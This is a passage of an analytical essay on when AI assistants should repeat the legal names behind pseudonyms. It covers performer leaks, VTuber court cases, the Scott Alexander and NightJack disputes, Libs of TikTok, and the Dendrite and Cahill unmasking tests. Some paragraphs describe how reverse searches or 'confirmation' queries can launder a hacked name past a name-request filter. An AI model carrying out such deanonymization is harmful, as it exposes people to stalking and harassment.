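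Search engines can repeat a claim without the doubts expressed on the page it came from. Vice reports that Google once displayed a figure for the average life expectancy of porn performers in the box at the top of its results. Google had taken the figure from a discussion in which people were checking whether it was true. The figure originally came from a clergyman's chart of 129 performers, which also listed their legal names. A search tool could similarly extract a disputed name from a Wikipedia discussion in which editors were arguing that it should be removed.

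An assistant then puts the name into a fluent sentence. If it has run a search, it may cite Wikipedia or IMDb, which are familiar to the user. If it recalls the name from training, it usually can't distinguish a name that a performer gave in an interview from one that someone took from her clinic.

No one has publicly traced a name from AIM's database to a chatbot's answer, but the individual steps are real, and those after the first don't require bad intentions. The performer can't easily stop the name from spreading. Complaining in public draws attention to it and may seem to confirm it, but if she says nothing, people go on copying it.

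### Testing rules on a new, an old and an acknowledged leak

Suppose someone breaks into the records of the company that pays out Tidewren's subscription income and posts her legal name, and a user later asks an assistant for it. An availability rule lets the assistant repeat any link between a persona and a legal name that an ordinary search turns up. A source-reliability rule lets it repeat a link that a reliable outlet has published. A stricter provenance rule allows this only if the assistant can trace the link to Tidewren's own public disclosure, or to a publisher that named her under its own responsibility and had a public reason for doing so.

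| Rule | Breach last week | Leak ten years ago | Leak that Tidewren later acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Gives the name until the list comes down | Gives the name | Gives the name |
| Source reliability | Withholds the name | Gives the name if a reference site counts as reliable | Gives the name if a reliable outlet carried her statement |
| Provenance | Withholds the name | Withholds the name unless a legitimate source turns up | Gives the name |

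The availability rule does the most damage soon after a breach, when taking the list down can still help. The Free Speech Coalition's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) records that someone posted the legal names of more than 13,000 adult performers that year. The coalition, an industry group, got the list taken offline within about a week. An assistant following the availability rule could have given out names throughout that week, and might have continued afterward if it had stored a copy. The source-reliability rule works well here because responsible newspapers report such a breach without printing the list.

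The origin of the 2024 list was still unknown when it was taken down, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *FSC Helps Take Down Major Adult Performer Doxxing Leak*. A provenance rule therefore has to cover names that nobody can trace. A rule that withholds only names proved to be stolen will fail in the first days of nearly every breach. It makes more sense to require a legitimate origin before repeating a name, much as Wikipedia puts the burden of proof on the editor who wants to add something.

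An assistant can still help people affected by a breach by explaining what happened and how to report a page. The coalition built a tool that let performers check whether they were on the list without circulating the list itself. If such a tool accepts any name from anyone, a suspicious employer could type in an employee's name and learn that she is a performer. The coalition didn't explain in its announcement how it dealt with this. An assistant that agreed to check names against a leaked list would have the same problem.

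After ten years, the source-reliability rule looks much weaker, because Tidewren's legal name may by now be on a reference site, where an assistant would reasonably expect to find facts. The provenance rule is also harder to apply, because the original page may have vanished. When BangBros destroyed Porn WikiLeaks' data, it removed a dangerous source, but perhaps also the easiest way to show that a name on another site had come from there. Because the burden of proof is on whoever wants to repeat the name, the assistant still withholds it. It will sometimes withhold a name that Tidewren willingly gave to a magazine whose website has since closed. That seems acceptable, because she can easily state the name again but can't take it back from strangers.

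The acknowledged leak shows why a provenance rule must not depend only on where a name first appeared. If Tidewren now publishes a book under both names, refusing to connect them would be silly, even though a thief connected them first. Her own statement is a new and better source. The source-reliability rule could wrongly exclude a statement on her own website because no newspaper had repeated it. Wikipedia avoids this mistake by allowing, within limits, what people publish about themselves as a source.

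Tidewren hasn't publicly acknowledged the leaked name by giving it to the police or by asking IMDb to remove it, although both acts imply that it is correct. An assistant that treated a removal request as confirmation would punish her for asking. An acknowledgement also covers only what she chose to disclose. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in 2024, in a case that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta. It held that his public statement about his sexual orientation did not entitle the company to process other data about his orientation. If Tidewren's leaked file also contained her address and her sister's telephone number, putting her legal name on a book cover would not make either of them public.

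## Streamers and VTubers whose names are an open secret

Some identity links become widely known without anyone stealing information. Fans recognize a voice from an older channel, compare notes and post their conclusion on a wiki, while the performer neither confirms nor denies it. The clearest example is VTubers, streamers who perform through an animated avatar, usually with software that copies their movements onto it. Viewers still hear the performer's real voice. An assistant that has read the fan wikis may be able to connect the avatar to an older channel, a photograph and a legal name.

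### The character and the person inside

Many VTubers work for agencies. The two best known are the Japanese companies Cover, which runs the group Hololive, and ANYCOLOR, which runs Nijisanji. The agency normally owns the character, and the performer plays it under contract. If she leaves, the agency keeps the character and she starts again with a new name and avatar, but fans often recognize her voice.

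Japanese fans call the performer behind a VTuber *nakanohito*, "the person inside", and refer to an earlier persona as her "previous life". By convention, they don't mention either one in her chat or under her videos. Fans can read about the previous life on a wiki, as long as they don't bring it up during her stream. In terms of contextual integrity, the norm governs where fans may pass the information on.

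Cover and ANYCOLOR present their performers to the public only as their characters. Contracts can be stricter. Monolith Law Office's *Explaining the Legal Response to Rights Infringement and Defamation*, a Japanese law firm's guide, describes a performer whose agency had forbidden her to appear in real life as an individual. A performer under such a contract can't easily correct a wiki that names the wrong person.

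The agencies have been more vocal about abuse. They issued a joint statement warning about it on 5 December 2022, according to the lawyer Matsuo (2024) in *仮名・匿名で活動する主体に関する名誉権等の人格権法上の保護*, a study of how Japanese law protects people who act under pseudonyms. ANYCOLOR has since announced a court victory over online attacks on one of its performers (Nante Japan, *Anycolor Wins Slander Case on Behalf of Yuki Chihiro*). Cover has also gone to court in its own name. In *発信者情報開示請求控訴事件* (2023), an appeal over an illustration, the judges ordered the internet provider SoftBank to give Cover the details of an anonymous Twitter user. Owning the copyright in the artwork lets an agency sue without involving the performer, but it doesn't help when someone posts the performer's legal name on a forum.

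### Insults aimed at an avatar

Performers have brought cases themselves, often against internet providers, to find out who wrote a post. Matsuo found 19 VTuber rulings in four commercial databases as of June 2023. Defendants commonly argue that the post was about a cartoon character and that a character has no rights.

On 26 April 2021, the Tokyo District Court ruled that insults against a VTuber character were aimed at the woman who performed it. She had described leaving a restaurant meal unfinished, and forum users blamed her upbringing by a single parent. The provider argued that several people usually run a VTuber, so nobody could equate the character with the plaintiff. The court rejected this defence because she alone performed the character, which the agency had designed around her after discussions with her. She supplied the voice and movements and talked about her own life, so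 the character's activities reflected her personality.

The Osaka District Court reached a similar result on 31 August 2022. The plaintiff played a pirate captain, and a forum user had written that she was stupid and immature because she had no mother. Katabira's case note on the ruling, *バーチャルYouTuber本人（中の人）の名誉感情侵害* (2024), quotes the court's comparison of the avatar to a costume the performer wears. Katabira thinks the context of the post mattered more than the costume comparison. Forum users had been arguing about whether she was really ill and why she had stopped tweeting, and such complaints only make sense about a living person.

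Both courts found an injury to "feelings of honour", meaning a person's own sense of her worth. Japanese law treats this separately from defamation, which concerns her reputation with others. An insult is unlawful only if it goes beyond what society tolerates. Some courts have held that the victim of such an insult need not be identifiable to others, so a performer can win without anyone learning her legal name.

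Courts do not always treat an insult to a VTuber as an insult to the performer. A Tokyo ruling of 8 June 2021 rejected a claim over posts calling a VTuber vulgar and newly rich, because the posts did not draw on the performer's own life or family. In *バーチャルYouTuberの人格権・著作者人格権・実演家人格権*, the legal scholar Harada (2021) distinguishes "person-type" VTubers, who are closely tied to the performer, from "character-type" ones, who are closer to a role in a cartoon. Matsuo points out that many fall in between, and that one person may supply the voice while another supplies the movements. A wiki that names "the real person" behind such a VTuber may have named only one of several.

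The courts in these rulings considered whether a real person was behind the avatar, which is a separate question from her name. In a threat case in December 2022, a court reasoned that a computer-generated character has no body to harm, so the threat must have been aimed at the performer. An assistant can likewise explain, without naming the performer, that abuse of a VTuber hurts a real person.

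### Posts that revealed the performer

Japanese courts judge privacy claims by a test from a 1964 case about the novel *After the Banquet*. The information must concern private life or be likely to be taken that way, an ordinary person in the plaintiff's position must want it kept private, and the public must not already know it. Courts then weigh the plaintiff's interest in privacy against the reasons for publishing. Of the three requirements, an open secret is most likely to fail the third.

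On 22 December 2020 the Tokyo District Court found that a post giving a VTuber's real name and age had violated her privacy. The court reasoned that names and ages are basic identifying information, and that they are private when a person has deliberately worked online under another name without disclosing them. The lawyer Nakazaki quotes this reasoning in *本人（中の人）とアバターの関係性* (2023), slides for a government study group.

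The court dealt directly with an open secret in another ruling of 8 June 2021. Someone had posted a slightly blurred photograph on a fan thread and suggested that it showed the person behind a VTuber. The performer had originally posted the photograph on a personal account unconnected to the character. According to Monolith Law Office, the provider argued that the performer was widely known online to be a certain broadcaster on the Japanese video site Niconico, whose face was easy to find.

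The performer still won. The court compared her to entertainers who work in masks or costumes, and accepted that a VTuber might hide her face to protect the character's image. Even if she had once published the photograph herself, or others had already connected it to the character, she clearly did not want anyone to spread it again as a picture of the person behind the avatar. She had published it without revealing that she was the VTuber.

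A different performer, who streamed under one name and had used two others as a VTuber, lost her case in January 2024. A forum user had written that at 33 she should stop talking about licking knives and wanting to kill someone. In *発信者情報開示請求事件* (2024), the Tokyo District Court noted that searching for her streaming name and the word "age" brought up many pages with her age and date of birth. She replied that she had never disclosed her age and that the pages only repeated a rumour. The court held that her age wasn't private because she had not shown that it was unknown to the public.

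The court also said she would have lost even if her age had been private. The poster needed to mention her age to make the criticism, and nothing showed that disclosing it would harm her streaming, since she had won her fans through her conversation, voice, ideas and personality.

The 2021 and 2024 rulings are hard to reconcile fully. Part of the difference is that strangers can recognize someone in the street by her face but not by her age. But the 2024 court also let other people's repetition defeat her claim, even though she had not started it. That is close to the availability rule for leaked names, and it means people who spread a rumour widely enough create the evidence that it is no longer private. The 2021 approach seems better for an assistant because it depends on what the performer herself chose to connect.

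### What Dream made public

Dream, an American who plays the video game Minecraft, attracted tens of millions of YouTube subscribers without showing his face. Strangers still found his home. In October 2022 he took off his mask in a video.

Dream publicly linked his persona to his face in the video, so an assistant can now say that he has shown his face and direct a user to the video. He also introduced himself by a first name that fans already knew. He did not share his address, and showing his face did not give anyone permission to repeat what the strangers had found. It also did not verify any full name that a wiki might print beside a picture from the video.

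Dream could decide this for himself because he owned his persona. A VTuber under contract may not be free to do the same, so her silence does not mean she is indifferent to what fans say about her.

### An older channel, a photograph and a legal name

Suppose a fan wiki lists Mossgate as Tidewren's former streaming name, along with a photograph from Mossgate's channel and a legal name. These are three separate claims that may come from different sources, though fans tend to treat them as a single fact about who Tidewren really is. Fans who correctly recognized her voice may still have the wrong surname.

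Repeating the link to Mossgate is the easiest to defend. Both channels are public work, and a viewer who enjoys one may want to watch the other. If Mossgate sold coaching sessions and disappeared with the money, Tidewren's customers have good reason to know about the link. Treating two personas as one person can also help the performer. On 17 December 2021, the Tokyo District Court decided a case involving a woman who worked both as a YouTuber and as a Hololive VTuber. The court relied on the fact that this connection was already public online to find that a post about her YouTube persona was about her.

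The best argument against repeating the link is that the older channel may lead people to her legal name and other personal details. Mossgate may have shown her face, mentioned her school or used an email address containing her surname. In the photograph case, the provider argued in part that the performer's supposed earlier career had already made her face easy to find. If Tidewren has mentioned Mossgate publicly, an assistant can repeat what she said. If the wiki is the only source, the assistant would need information about what Mossgate's old videos reveal before it could call the link harmless, and it usually won't have that information. It can still discuss each channel separately.

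Showing or describing a photograph is harder to justify. The strongest argument for it is that she published the photograph herself, perhaps to thousands of viewers, and people don't normally treat their faces as secrets. That would settle the matter if she had shown her face as Tidewren, but she showed it as Mossgate, which is different for the reasons given in the 2021 ruling. A photograph also lets a follower recognize her at a railway station without knowing her name, and if the wiki has the wrong photograph, the follower may approach a stranger instead.

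The strongest reason to repeat the legal name is accountability. Someone with a legal claim against Tidewren may need it, and checking a wiki costs less than hiring a lawyer. However, a guess posted on a wiki is a poor basis for a legal claim, and if she works for an agency, the injured person can start with the agency, which has a public name and address. Most fans can watch, criticize and discuss everything she has made without her legal name, while a hostile user can use it to look for her home or her relatives. An assistant should therefore not repeat the name when its only source is a wiki, even if it is willing to mention Mossgate.

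### When thousands already know

The obvious objection is that refusing protects nobody once thousands of people know. Anyone who wants the wiki page can find it in seconds, and an assistant looks foolish if it claims to have no information about something every regular viewer knows. Refusing may also push users towards forums that are much less careful with the facts. The objection is strong for the link to Mossgate, particularly if fans discuss it openly and she jokes about it herself.

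It is weaker for her legal name, because the "thousands" who know it can still be a small part of her audience. If 5,000 of Tidewren's 200,000 followers know the name, 97.5% don't, and her landlord and colleagues may not either. The assistant's answer matters mainly to people who don't know the name, including newcomers who have never heard of the fans' convention and have no reason to follow it.

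Many of the 5,000 may also only think they know the performer's name because they read an unsourced claim on a wiki. If an assistant repeats that name and the user posts the answer, the post becomes another page that later searches can find. Under the reasoning of the 2024 ruling, the performer could lose her legal claim to privacy if enough such pages exist.

Refusing to give the name keeps the assistant from volunteering it to someone who only asked about the stream, and avoids adding another copy of it. These benefits are modest, since a determined person can still find the name with a search engine, and a badly worded refusal can undo them by hinting that the name is right.

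## Newspapers that named the bloggers Scott Alexander and NightJack

Fan wiki editors rarely have to answer for the names they post, whereas a newspaper has editors and lawyers and can lose in court. That is a good reason to let an AI assistant repeat an identity link that a newspaper has published, but two disputes over bloggers show the limits of relying on that accountability. The New York Times planned to print the surname of the psychiatrist who blogged as Scott Alexander, and he disclosed it first. The Times of London named the police detective who blogged as NightJack after telling a court that its reporter had identified him from public sources, when the reporter had in fact broken into his email.

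### The surname Scott Alexander kept off his blog

Slate Star Codex was a blog about science, medicine and politics with many readers in the technology industry. Its author, a psychiatrist in California, signed it with his first and middle names, Scott Alexander. In June 2020 the New York Times reporter Cade Metz was preparing an article about it. Alexander (2020) wrote that he had expected a mostly positive piece, partly about how the blog had been ahead of events on the coronavirus, until Metz told him he had discovered Alexander's surname and would print it. Alexander deleted the blog, which had 1,557 posts, and put up a protest in its place.

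Alexander withheld his surname for two reasons. Psychiatrists try to keep their personal lives out of treatment, and he didn't want patients reading his daily opinions. He had also received death threats, and according to CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site that defended his pseudonymity, someone had swatted a regular commenter on the blog. The Desk's *Popular science blog closes* (2020) reports his complaint that the reporter dismissed these concerns.

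About 513,000 people read the protest, and the New York Times published nothing that year. Alexander told readers his surname in *Still Alive* in January 2021. By then he had left his job, taken advice on his personal security, arranged to earn a living from the newsletter company Substack and begun setting up his own practice. Quillette's *Scott Alexander, Philosopher King of the Weird People* (2021) notes that the newspaper's February article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", gave his full name only after he had published it himself.

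Strictly speaking, the New York Times never exposed Alexander, but he gave up the pseudonym because the paper planned to do so. He later explained that he had gone back to blogging under his real name so that he would no longer live under the threat of exposure. Because he acknowledged the link himself, an assistant can state it. He acted under pressure, but he chose the moment and had seven months to prepare, whereas Siri Dahl acknowledged her name only after strangers were already using it.

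### Partial pseudonymity

Alexander's surname had never been well hidden. He had published papers under it, and a few hostile readers had found it and taunted him with it. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex* (ZMD, 2024), Metz said that finding it took him less than five minutes. This is partial pseudonymity, in which the legal name doesn't appear beside the work but people who look for it can find it.

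Alexander still had something to lose, even though Metz had easily found his surname by starting from the blog. Alexander cared about the reverse search, from his surname to the blog, because that is the one a patient or an employer would make.

Alexander says in *Still Alive* that he once blogged under his real name, and that an interviewer for a psychiatry post searched for the name, found the blog and questioned whether a blogger could be a responsible professional. He didn't get that job or any other training place that year. He then deleted the blog and started again under the pseudonym, leaving some older pages about himself online so that a casual search for his full name would lead to those. His *Statement on New York Times Article*, written a month later, gives a simpler account in which he had used only his first and middle names since college. A New York Times profile containing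 both his pseudonym and his surname would probably have appeared near the top of any search for the surname, and led casual searchers to the pseudonymous blog.

The direction of the request matters for an assistant too. A user who asks for the surname of the Slate Star Codex blogger is plainly asking for a legal name. Asking whether a certain doctor has written anything online seeks the same link in reverse but looks like an ordinary background check, so a safeguard that only detects requests for legal names would miss it. For someone like Alexander in 2019, answering the second question would have done more damage than answering the first.

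Metz replied that Alexander had created the difficulty himself by choosing to be a popular blogger as well as a psychiatrist. He also argued that a newspaper can't serve its purpose if it leaves out obvious facts, and that it withholds them only for a very good reason, such as when someone is in a war zone. This argument has some merit, since readers who could find the name in five minutes might well think less of a newspaper that treated it as a mystery. Alexander admitted that his anonymity made him feel safe and comfortable but probably wasn't necessary to keep him alive.

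The claim that a rule required the New York Times to publish Alexander's name is less convincing. Four Times journalists wrote to him about the paper's standards, and each explained them differently. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* adds that the Times had recently granted anonymity in roughly similar situations.

Readers of ZMD's interview still disagree about whether the disclosure hurt Alexander. Some point out that the consequences he feared never arrived and that he seems better off financially on Substack. Others answer that he had already suffered much of the harm by leaving his job. The second group has the stronger argument, because his later success is weak evidence of what would have happened if his surname had appeared in June 2020, while he was still treating patients at a clinic he didn't own. Callers were trying to get him fired even before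 he published his surname.

### NightJack and the High Court

NightJack was the pseudonym of a serving detective constable in Lancashire, England. He blogged about police work, criticized government ministers and won the Orwell Prize for political writing. In May 2009 a reporter at The Times told him the paper was going to name him, and he asked the High Court for an injunction to stop it. The newspaper already had his name, whereas in the more common kind of case someone asks a court to make a website hand over a user's details.

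In *The Author of A Blog v Times Newspapers Ltd*, Eady (2009) refused to stop The Times from naming the detective who wrote NightJack. English judges decide such claims in two stages, asking first whether the claimant could reasonably expect the information to stay private, and then whether some public interest outweighs that expectation. The detective failed at the first stage because, the judge wrote, "blogging is essentially a public rather than a private activity". In earlier cases without a prior relationship of confidence, the successful claimants were protecting facts about their sex lives, health, money or families. Eady knew of no case in which the information had such a public side.

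Eady also considered the second stage, in case he was wrong about the first. Police regulations restrict what officers may disclose and how they may behave off duty, and he didn't think it was the court's job to keep an officer's possible breaches from his superiors. The detective's lawyer argued that readers needed to know only that the author was a serving police officer. Eady disagreed, because an author may have "an axe to grind" and because knowing an insider's seniority or experience can help readers.

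The first stage is the weaker part of the judgment, because publishing a blog doesn't make the blogger's name public. The Tokyo District Court reasoned the other way in 2020 when it held that a VTuber's name was private because she had deliberately worked online under another one. The legal blog Head of Legal accepted that the NightJack ruling might be sound law but wanted the law changed so that anyone exposing such a blogger would have to show a public interest. Eady's point about rank and experience is also not enough to justify naming NightJack, because The Times could have told its readers that he was a detective constable, and how long he had served, without identifying him.

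The paper named him. He deleted the blog, and The Drum (2014) reports that his force disciplined him.

### What the court did not know

The judge had assumed that the reporter identified NightJack "by a process of deduction and detective work", mostly on the internet. Three years later the Leveson Inquiry, a public inquiry into British press standards, obtained the newspaper's internal emails and learned otherwise.

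According to Kingsley Napley's *Alastair Brett v Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) [2014] EWHC 2974 (Admin)* (2014), a law firm's account of the later disciplinary case, the reporter told Alastair Brett, the paper's legal manager, on 20 May 2009 that he had identified the blogger by getting into his email account. Brett replied that this was unacceptable and that the paper could not publish the story if it was based on unlawfully obtained information. The reporter thought he could find the same name through public sources, and ten days later he wrote that he had "cracked it". In his witness statement, he described only the identification from public sources. When the blogger's solicitors asked about email access, Brett called the suggestion a "baseless allegation", and he never told the paper's own barristers what had happened. In 2014 a judge found that Brett had recklessly allowed the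 court to be misled.

The Times settled the detective's claim for £42,500 plus his legal costs, according to Press Gazette's *Times pays out £42,500 for Nightjack deception* (2012). He had alleged breach of confidence, misuse of private information and deceit. No court decided the case on the true facts. Eady's view of blogging as a public activity might still have held on those facts, but he had also noted that the case before him involved no genuine breach of confidence.

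Checking a name is much easier than finding one. Once the reporter had got the detective's name from the inbox, he could look for public facts that fitted it, and he found enough to satisfy a court. Those facts confirmed the name but didn't show that anyone starting with only the blog would have found it.

An assistant can end up doing a search like the reporter's second one. Suppose a user breaks into Tidewren's private messages and learns her legal name. Without mentioning the messages, he gives an assistant the name and asks whether any public information links it to her. The assistant finds a matching degree and home town, which the user can now cite as the way he identified her. The assistant has then helped him hide the break-in, even though confirming a link can seem the most modest of the three kinds of help.

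The case also shows a limit of the provenance rule. In 2010, an assistant that traced NightJack's name to its source would have found a national newspaper and a High Court judgment describing the detective work. Both were reasonable to rely on, but both were wrong about where the name came from, and even careful source-checking would not have avoided that mistake before the inquiry. An assistant could have avoided repeating the name only by asking whether the user needed it.

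### The argument for naming Libs of TikTok

Among these disputes, the public-interest case for naming the person behind an account is strongest for Libs of TikTok, a Twitter account that reposted other people's videos, mostly by LGBTQ people, with captions meant to provoke outrage. The Washington Post named the woman who ran it on 19 April 2022. Lorenz (2022), in *Meet the woman behind Libs of TikTok*, reported that the account had more than 648,000 followers, that Fox News regularly used its material, and that the press secretary to Florida's governor credited it with "opening her eyes" on a bill restricting what schools could teach about sexuality and gender. Its owner boasted that several teachers had lost their jobs after she featured them. One former teacher had received death threats since appearing on the account.

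The first argument for naming her was her influence. People who shape legislation usually do so under their own names, and the public can ask who pays them and what else they want. Lorenz later raised a related concern about hidden interests in an interview transcribed in Grabien's *WaPo's Taylor Lorenz*, saying that before she investigated, the account might have belonged to a foreign actor. The concern was reasonable, since Lorenz also found that a Republican operative had applied to trademark the account's name, although its owner said she ran it alone.

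Another argument for naming the account's owner is what Gary Marx calls reciprocity. The account put identifiable teachers in front of hundreds of thousands of strangers, some of whom harassed them, while its owner gave interviews anonymously. It seems unfair that only the teachers had to live with the consequences of being known. The Post's defenders could add that the owner's name wasn't much of a secret. Tamkin (2022), in *Who has the right to be anonymous?*, says that the article "confirmed" the name, because the account's owner had already left it in a public record connected with the account.

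Critics replied that she was a private citizen. In AllSides' *Was Libs of TikTok Doxxed by The Washington Post?* (2022), the journalist Glenn Greenwald argues that reporters should expose powerful institutions, such as intelligence agencies and Wall Street, rather than individuals with bad politics. That distinction doesn't fit an account that a governor's office listened to. Alexander's objection, made a year earlier about his own case, is harder to answer. He wrote that most people who become influential online didn't set out to be, and that "If influence takes away your protection, then none of us are safe". A student with a small anonymous account could lose her privacy because someone famous started reading it. He would require an actual public interest in a name before it was published, and he doubted that even Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, met that standard.

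Influence alone seems too loose a test, because it justifies examining what someone says and does but not learning their name. The case for naming the person behind Libs of TikTok was stronger because it combined influence with harm to identifiable people and real uncertainty about who ran the account.

Even so, the Post published more than this case required. Jewish Journal's *WaPo Criticized for Revealing Person Behind Libs of TikTok Account* (2022) reports one objection, that the article gave her religion, which was irrelevant to the story and could attract antisemites. The article also initially linked to a professional licence that critics said displayed her address. Mediaite's *Washington Post Called Out For False Claim in Statement Defending Taylor Lorenz* (2022) reports that the Post removed the link but stated that it had not published or linked to any details about her personal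 life.

The Washington Times (2022) reports that the account passed a million followers a week after the Post named her, a rise of more than 50%. This counts against the idea that exposure by itself restrains a popular account. It doesn't show that the Post was wrong to publish, since newspapers don't name people to reduce their following.

### Whether the criticism needs the name

Most of what people wanted to say about these three blogs and accounts was about the work published on them. An assistant can separate discussion of that work from deanonymization by replacing the legal name with the persona's name and checking whether a reader could still follow and test each claim.

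An assistant could have fully discussed whether the New York Times article on Slate Star Codex was fair to link Alexander to Charles Murray even before Alexander's surname was disclosed, because the surname has no bearing on that dispute. The article said that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Murray, a writer it described as having proposed a link between race and IQ. Alexander replied that in the post concerned he had agreed with Murray about something else, that retraining wouldn't rescue many poor workers and that a guaranteed income might. Some readers consider the article's sentence guilt by association, while others think it pointed to real sympathies but cited poor evidence for them. To judge which side is right, a user needs the post, an account of what Murray argued, and some thought about whether agreeing with him on income commits a person to agreeing with him on race. Other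 posts might help too.

*The Framers and the Framed*, from The Scholar's Stage, complains that people arguing about the article conflated several questions, including whether it was acceptable to reveal who Alexander was and whether the article misrepresented his blog. Someone can think the article was fair but naming him was wrong, or the reverse.

Some criticism does require the legal name. Suppose Tidewren tells her followers to vote against rent control and says she is a tenant with nothing to gain, but a viewer suspects that she owns a dozen flats. The viewer can check this in property records only if they know her legal name.

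Whoever checks the records needs Tidewren's legal name, but a newspaper could report that she owns twelve flats without printing that name, provided that readers trust the newspaper. This changes if she also sits on the city council that is about to vote on the measure, because voters can't act on a councillor's undeclared interest unless they know which councillor it is.

NightJack's case was more like that of the flats than that of the council. Checking whether he had written about his own investigations required comparing his posts with the cases he had worked on. His police force could do that, and The Times had already told it who he was. His lawyer therefore argued that there was no need to tell the public as well. Eady answered that readers were entitled to judge how police officers behave. Readers did have that right, but the lawyer had the better argument, because without access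 to the case files they could have checked very little with his name.

Much the same is true of Libs of TikTok. A critic can quote its posts to show that the account spread a false story about schools providing litter boxes for children who identify as cats, or that it called for teachers to be fired for telling their pupils they are gay. Only finding out who ran the account, and in whose interest, required investigating a person.

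### Borrowing a reporter's licence

A reporter who names someone does several things that an assistant answering a question does not. This is a reason to doubt an argument that an AI company might make, that its assistant should be free to do whatever a newspaper may do. News organizations also disagree among themselves about what a newspaper may do.

The reporter tells the subject before publishing, partly for accuracy, because the subject may have an explanation or may be the wrong person. Metz says that before publication he tells people what he intends to write and asks whether they object. Lorenz telephoned a number registered to the woman she was about to name, though the person who answered hung up. Notice also gives people a chance to protect themselves. The detective could go to court, and Alexander had time to rally half a million readers and rearrange his life. If an assistant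 had given either man's name to a user in a private chat, he would not have known until someone turned up.

A newspaper should also be able to explain how it knows a name is right, whereas a model may produce the correct name without being able to justify it. In April 2026, The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* described a journalist's tests in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 recognized her unpublished writing but gave reasons that were often "absolute nonsense". The model also attributed one friend's writing to another friend. An editor shouldn't print a name on that basis, even if the model usually guesses well.

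Editors are an imperfect safeguard. The Times misled a judge even though it had an editor, a legal manager and two barristers. Its home news editor apparently heard about the email access on 19 May 2009, according to evidence the paper's editor, James Harding, gave to the Leveson Inquiry. The Independent's *Times editors knew of hacking before court case* reports that Harding said he hadn't known his paper was fighting an injunction and had been too busy to read an email about the hacking.

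A newspaper's procedures still have some value, and an assistant loses something by lacking them. The emails survived, so an inquiry could read them. The detective knew whom to sue, and he won damages. A person whose name leaks through thousands of separate chats may never learn which assistant supplied it or see a record of why.

An assistant can still report what a newspaper has published, attributing it to the paper, when the user's question calls for it. It can also help a reporter without unmasking anyone. If the reporter already has a name, the assistant can check the draft for claims that would stand without it, or for details the story doesn't need, such as a religion or an address. It can also help write a letter telling the subject what the paper plans to print and asking for a reply.

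## Courts that decide whether a name comes out

American judges have developed a procedure for deciding whether to make a website reveal the legal name of a pseudonymous author when someone claims that the author's post injured them. Unlike an editor deciding whether to print a name, a judge usually has no stake in the story. An AI company could borrow some of the procedure's steps, though several depend on things an assistant can't do.

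### The right to leave a name off

In April 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Ohio. Some were unsigned, although state law required political literature to carry the issuer's name and address. The state's elections commission fined her $100. Education Week (1995) reported that the US Supreme Court struck down the law in 1995 by seven votes to two. Justice Stevens called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority".

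Ohio argued that names deter fraud and libel, but the Court answered that other Ohio laws already dealt with both. The state also said a name helps voters judge a message. According to the Federal Election Commission's summary, *McIntyre v. Ohio*, the Court replied that a private citizen's name means nothing to a reader who doesn't know her. Eady took almost the opposite view when he ruled on NightJack.

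The ruling left room for laws that make campaigns disclose their spending. The First Amendment right to speak anonymously restrains only the state, so a newspaper or an AI company can name a pseudonymous author without violating it. The right still matters in private disputes because an injured person who wants a name from an unwilling website needs a court order, and courts are part of the state.

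### Dendrite and Cahill

In 2000 someone calling themselves "xxplrr" posted nine comments on a Yahoo message board about Dendrite International, a New Jersey company that served the drug industry. The comments claimed that Dendrite was changing its accounting to boost its earnings and that its president was trying, and failing, to sell the company. Dendrite said the claims were false, sued for defamation and asked the court to let it get the poster's identity from Yahoo.

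In *Dendrite v. Doe*, the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division (2001) set out four steps for trial judges to follow before they order disclosure:

1. Notice: the plaintiff tries to tell the poster about the request, including by a message on the same board, and the poster gets time to oppose it.
2. Exact words: the plaintiff identifies the statements that were supposedly unlawful.
3. Evidence: the plaintiff produces enough evidence on every element of the claim to win if nobody contradicted it, which lawyers call a "prima facie" case.
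4. Balance: the judge weighs the poster's right to speak anonymously against the strength of that case and the plaintiff's need for the name.

Dendrite failed because it couldn't show that xxplrr's comments had harmed it. Its complaint would have survived an ordinary motion to dismiss, at which a judge assumes that the allegations are true. The company blamed the comments for falls in its share price, but the price rose after more of them than it fell, with a net gain of 3⅝ points over the days that followed them. An executive swore that the comments "may" make it harder to hire people, but the company offered no example. The trial judge let Dendrite pursue the identities of two other posters, so a plaintiff can get past these steps.

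Four years later, a town councilman in Delaware sued "Proud Citizen", who had written on a local newspaper's blog that the councilman was "paranoid" and showed "an obvious mental deterioration". The trial judge ordered the internet provider to disclose the poster's name because the claim had been brought in good faith. The judge also thought that the misspelling of Cahill as "Gahill" might suggest that the married councilman had an affair with a man. The Delaware Supreme Court thought a typing error was just as likely, and it dismissed the case in *John Doe No. 1 v. Patrick Cahill and Julia Cahill* (2005).

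The judges rejected the good-faith test because almost anyone can meet it, and because a plaintiff who learns a critic's name has already won something valuable and can drop the lawsuit and "simply seek revenge or retribution". They kept New Jersey's requirements of notice and evidence. They dropped the requirement to quote the poster's exact words, because a plaintiff with enough evidence will have done so anyway, and the separate balancing test, because the evidence requirement already strikes the balance. They also excused public figures from proving at this stage that the poster knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was, because a stranger's state of mind is hard to prove.

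The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press welcomed the ruling's likely influence but noted that it protected anonymous writers less than New Jersey's balancing test would have. New Jersey's courts apply that test less strictly to some people. In *Warren Hospital v. John Does*, the same appeals court said a trial judge was wrong to follow the Dendrite steps strictly for people who had allegedly hacked into a hospital's internal network to send its staff defamatory messages.

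### A bakery owner and a reviewer

Suppose a pseudonymous reviewer called Crumbhorn writes that a bakery sells the dullest bread in the county and that its "gluten-free" loaves contain wheat flour. The owner sues and asks the review site for Crumbhorn's legal name.

The owner first posts a notice under the review, asks the site to email Crumbhorn, and waits. Crumbhorn can oppose the request through a lawyer without revealing her name, as Proud Citizen did. When the owner sets out the exact words, half his complaint fails, because calling bread dull is an opinion. The remark about wheat flour is a factual claim that anyone can check, and it could drive away customers with coeliac disease.

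The owner's evidence is supplier invoices, a laboratory test of the loaf and a statement from a customer who took the review as an accusation of false labelling. In New Jersey he would also need evidence of harm, such as a café's cancellation of its order because of the review. Delaware doesn't require proof of harm for written defamation. If the laboratory finds wheat, he loses in both states and Crumbhorn keeps her pseudonym.

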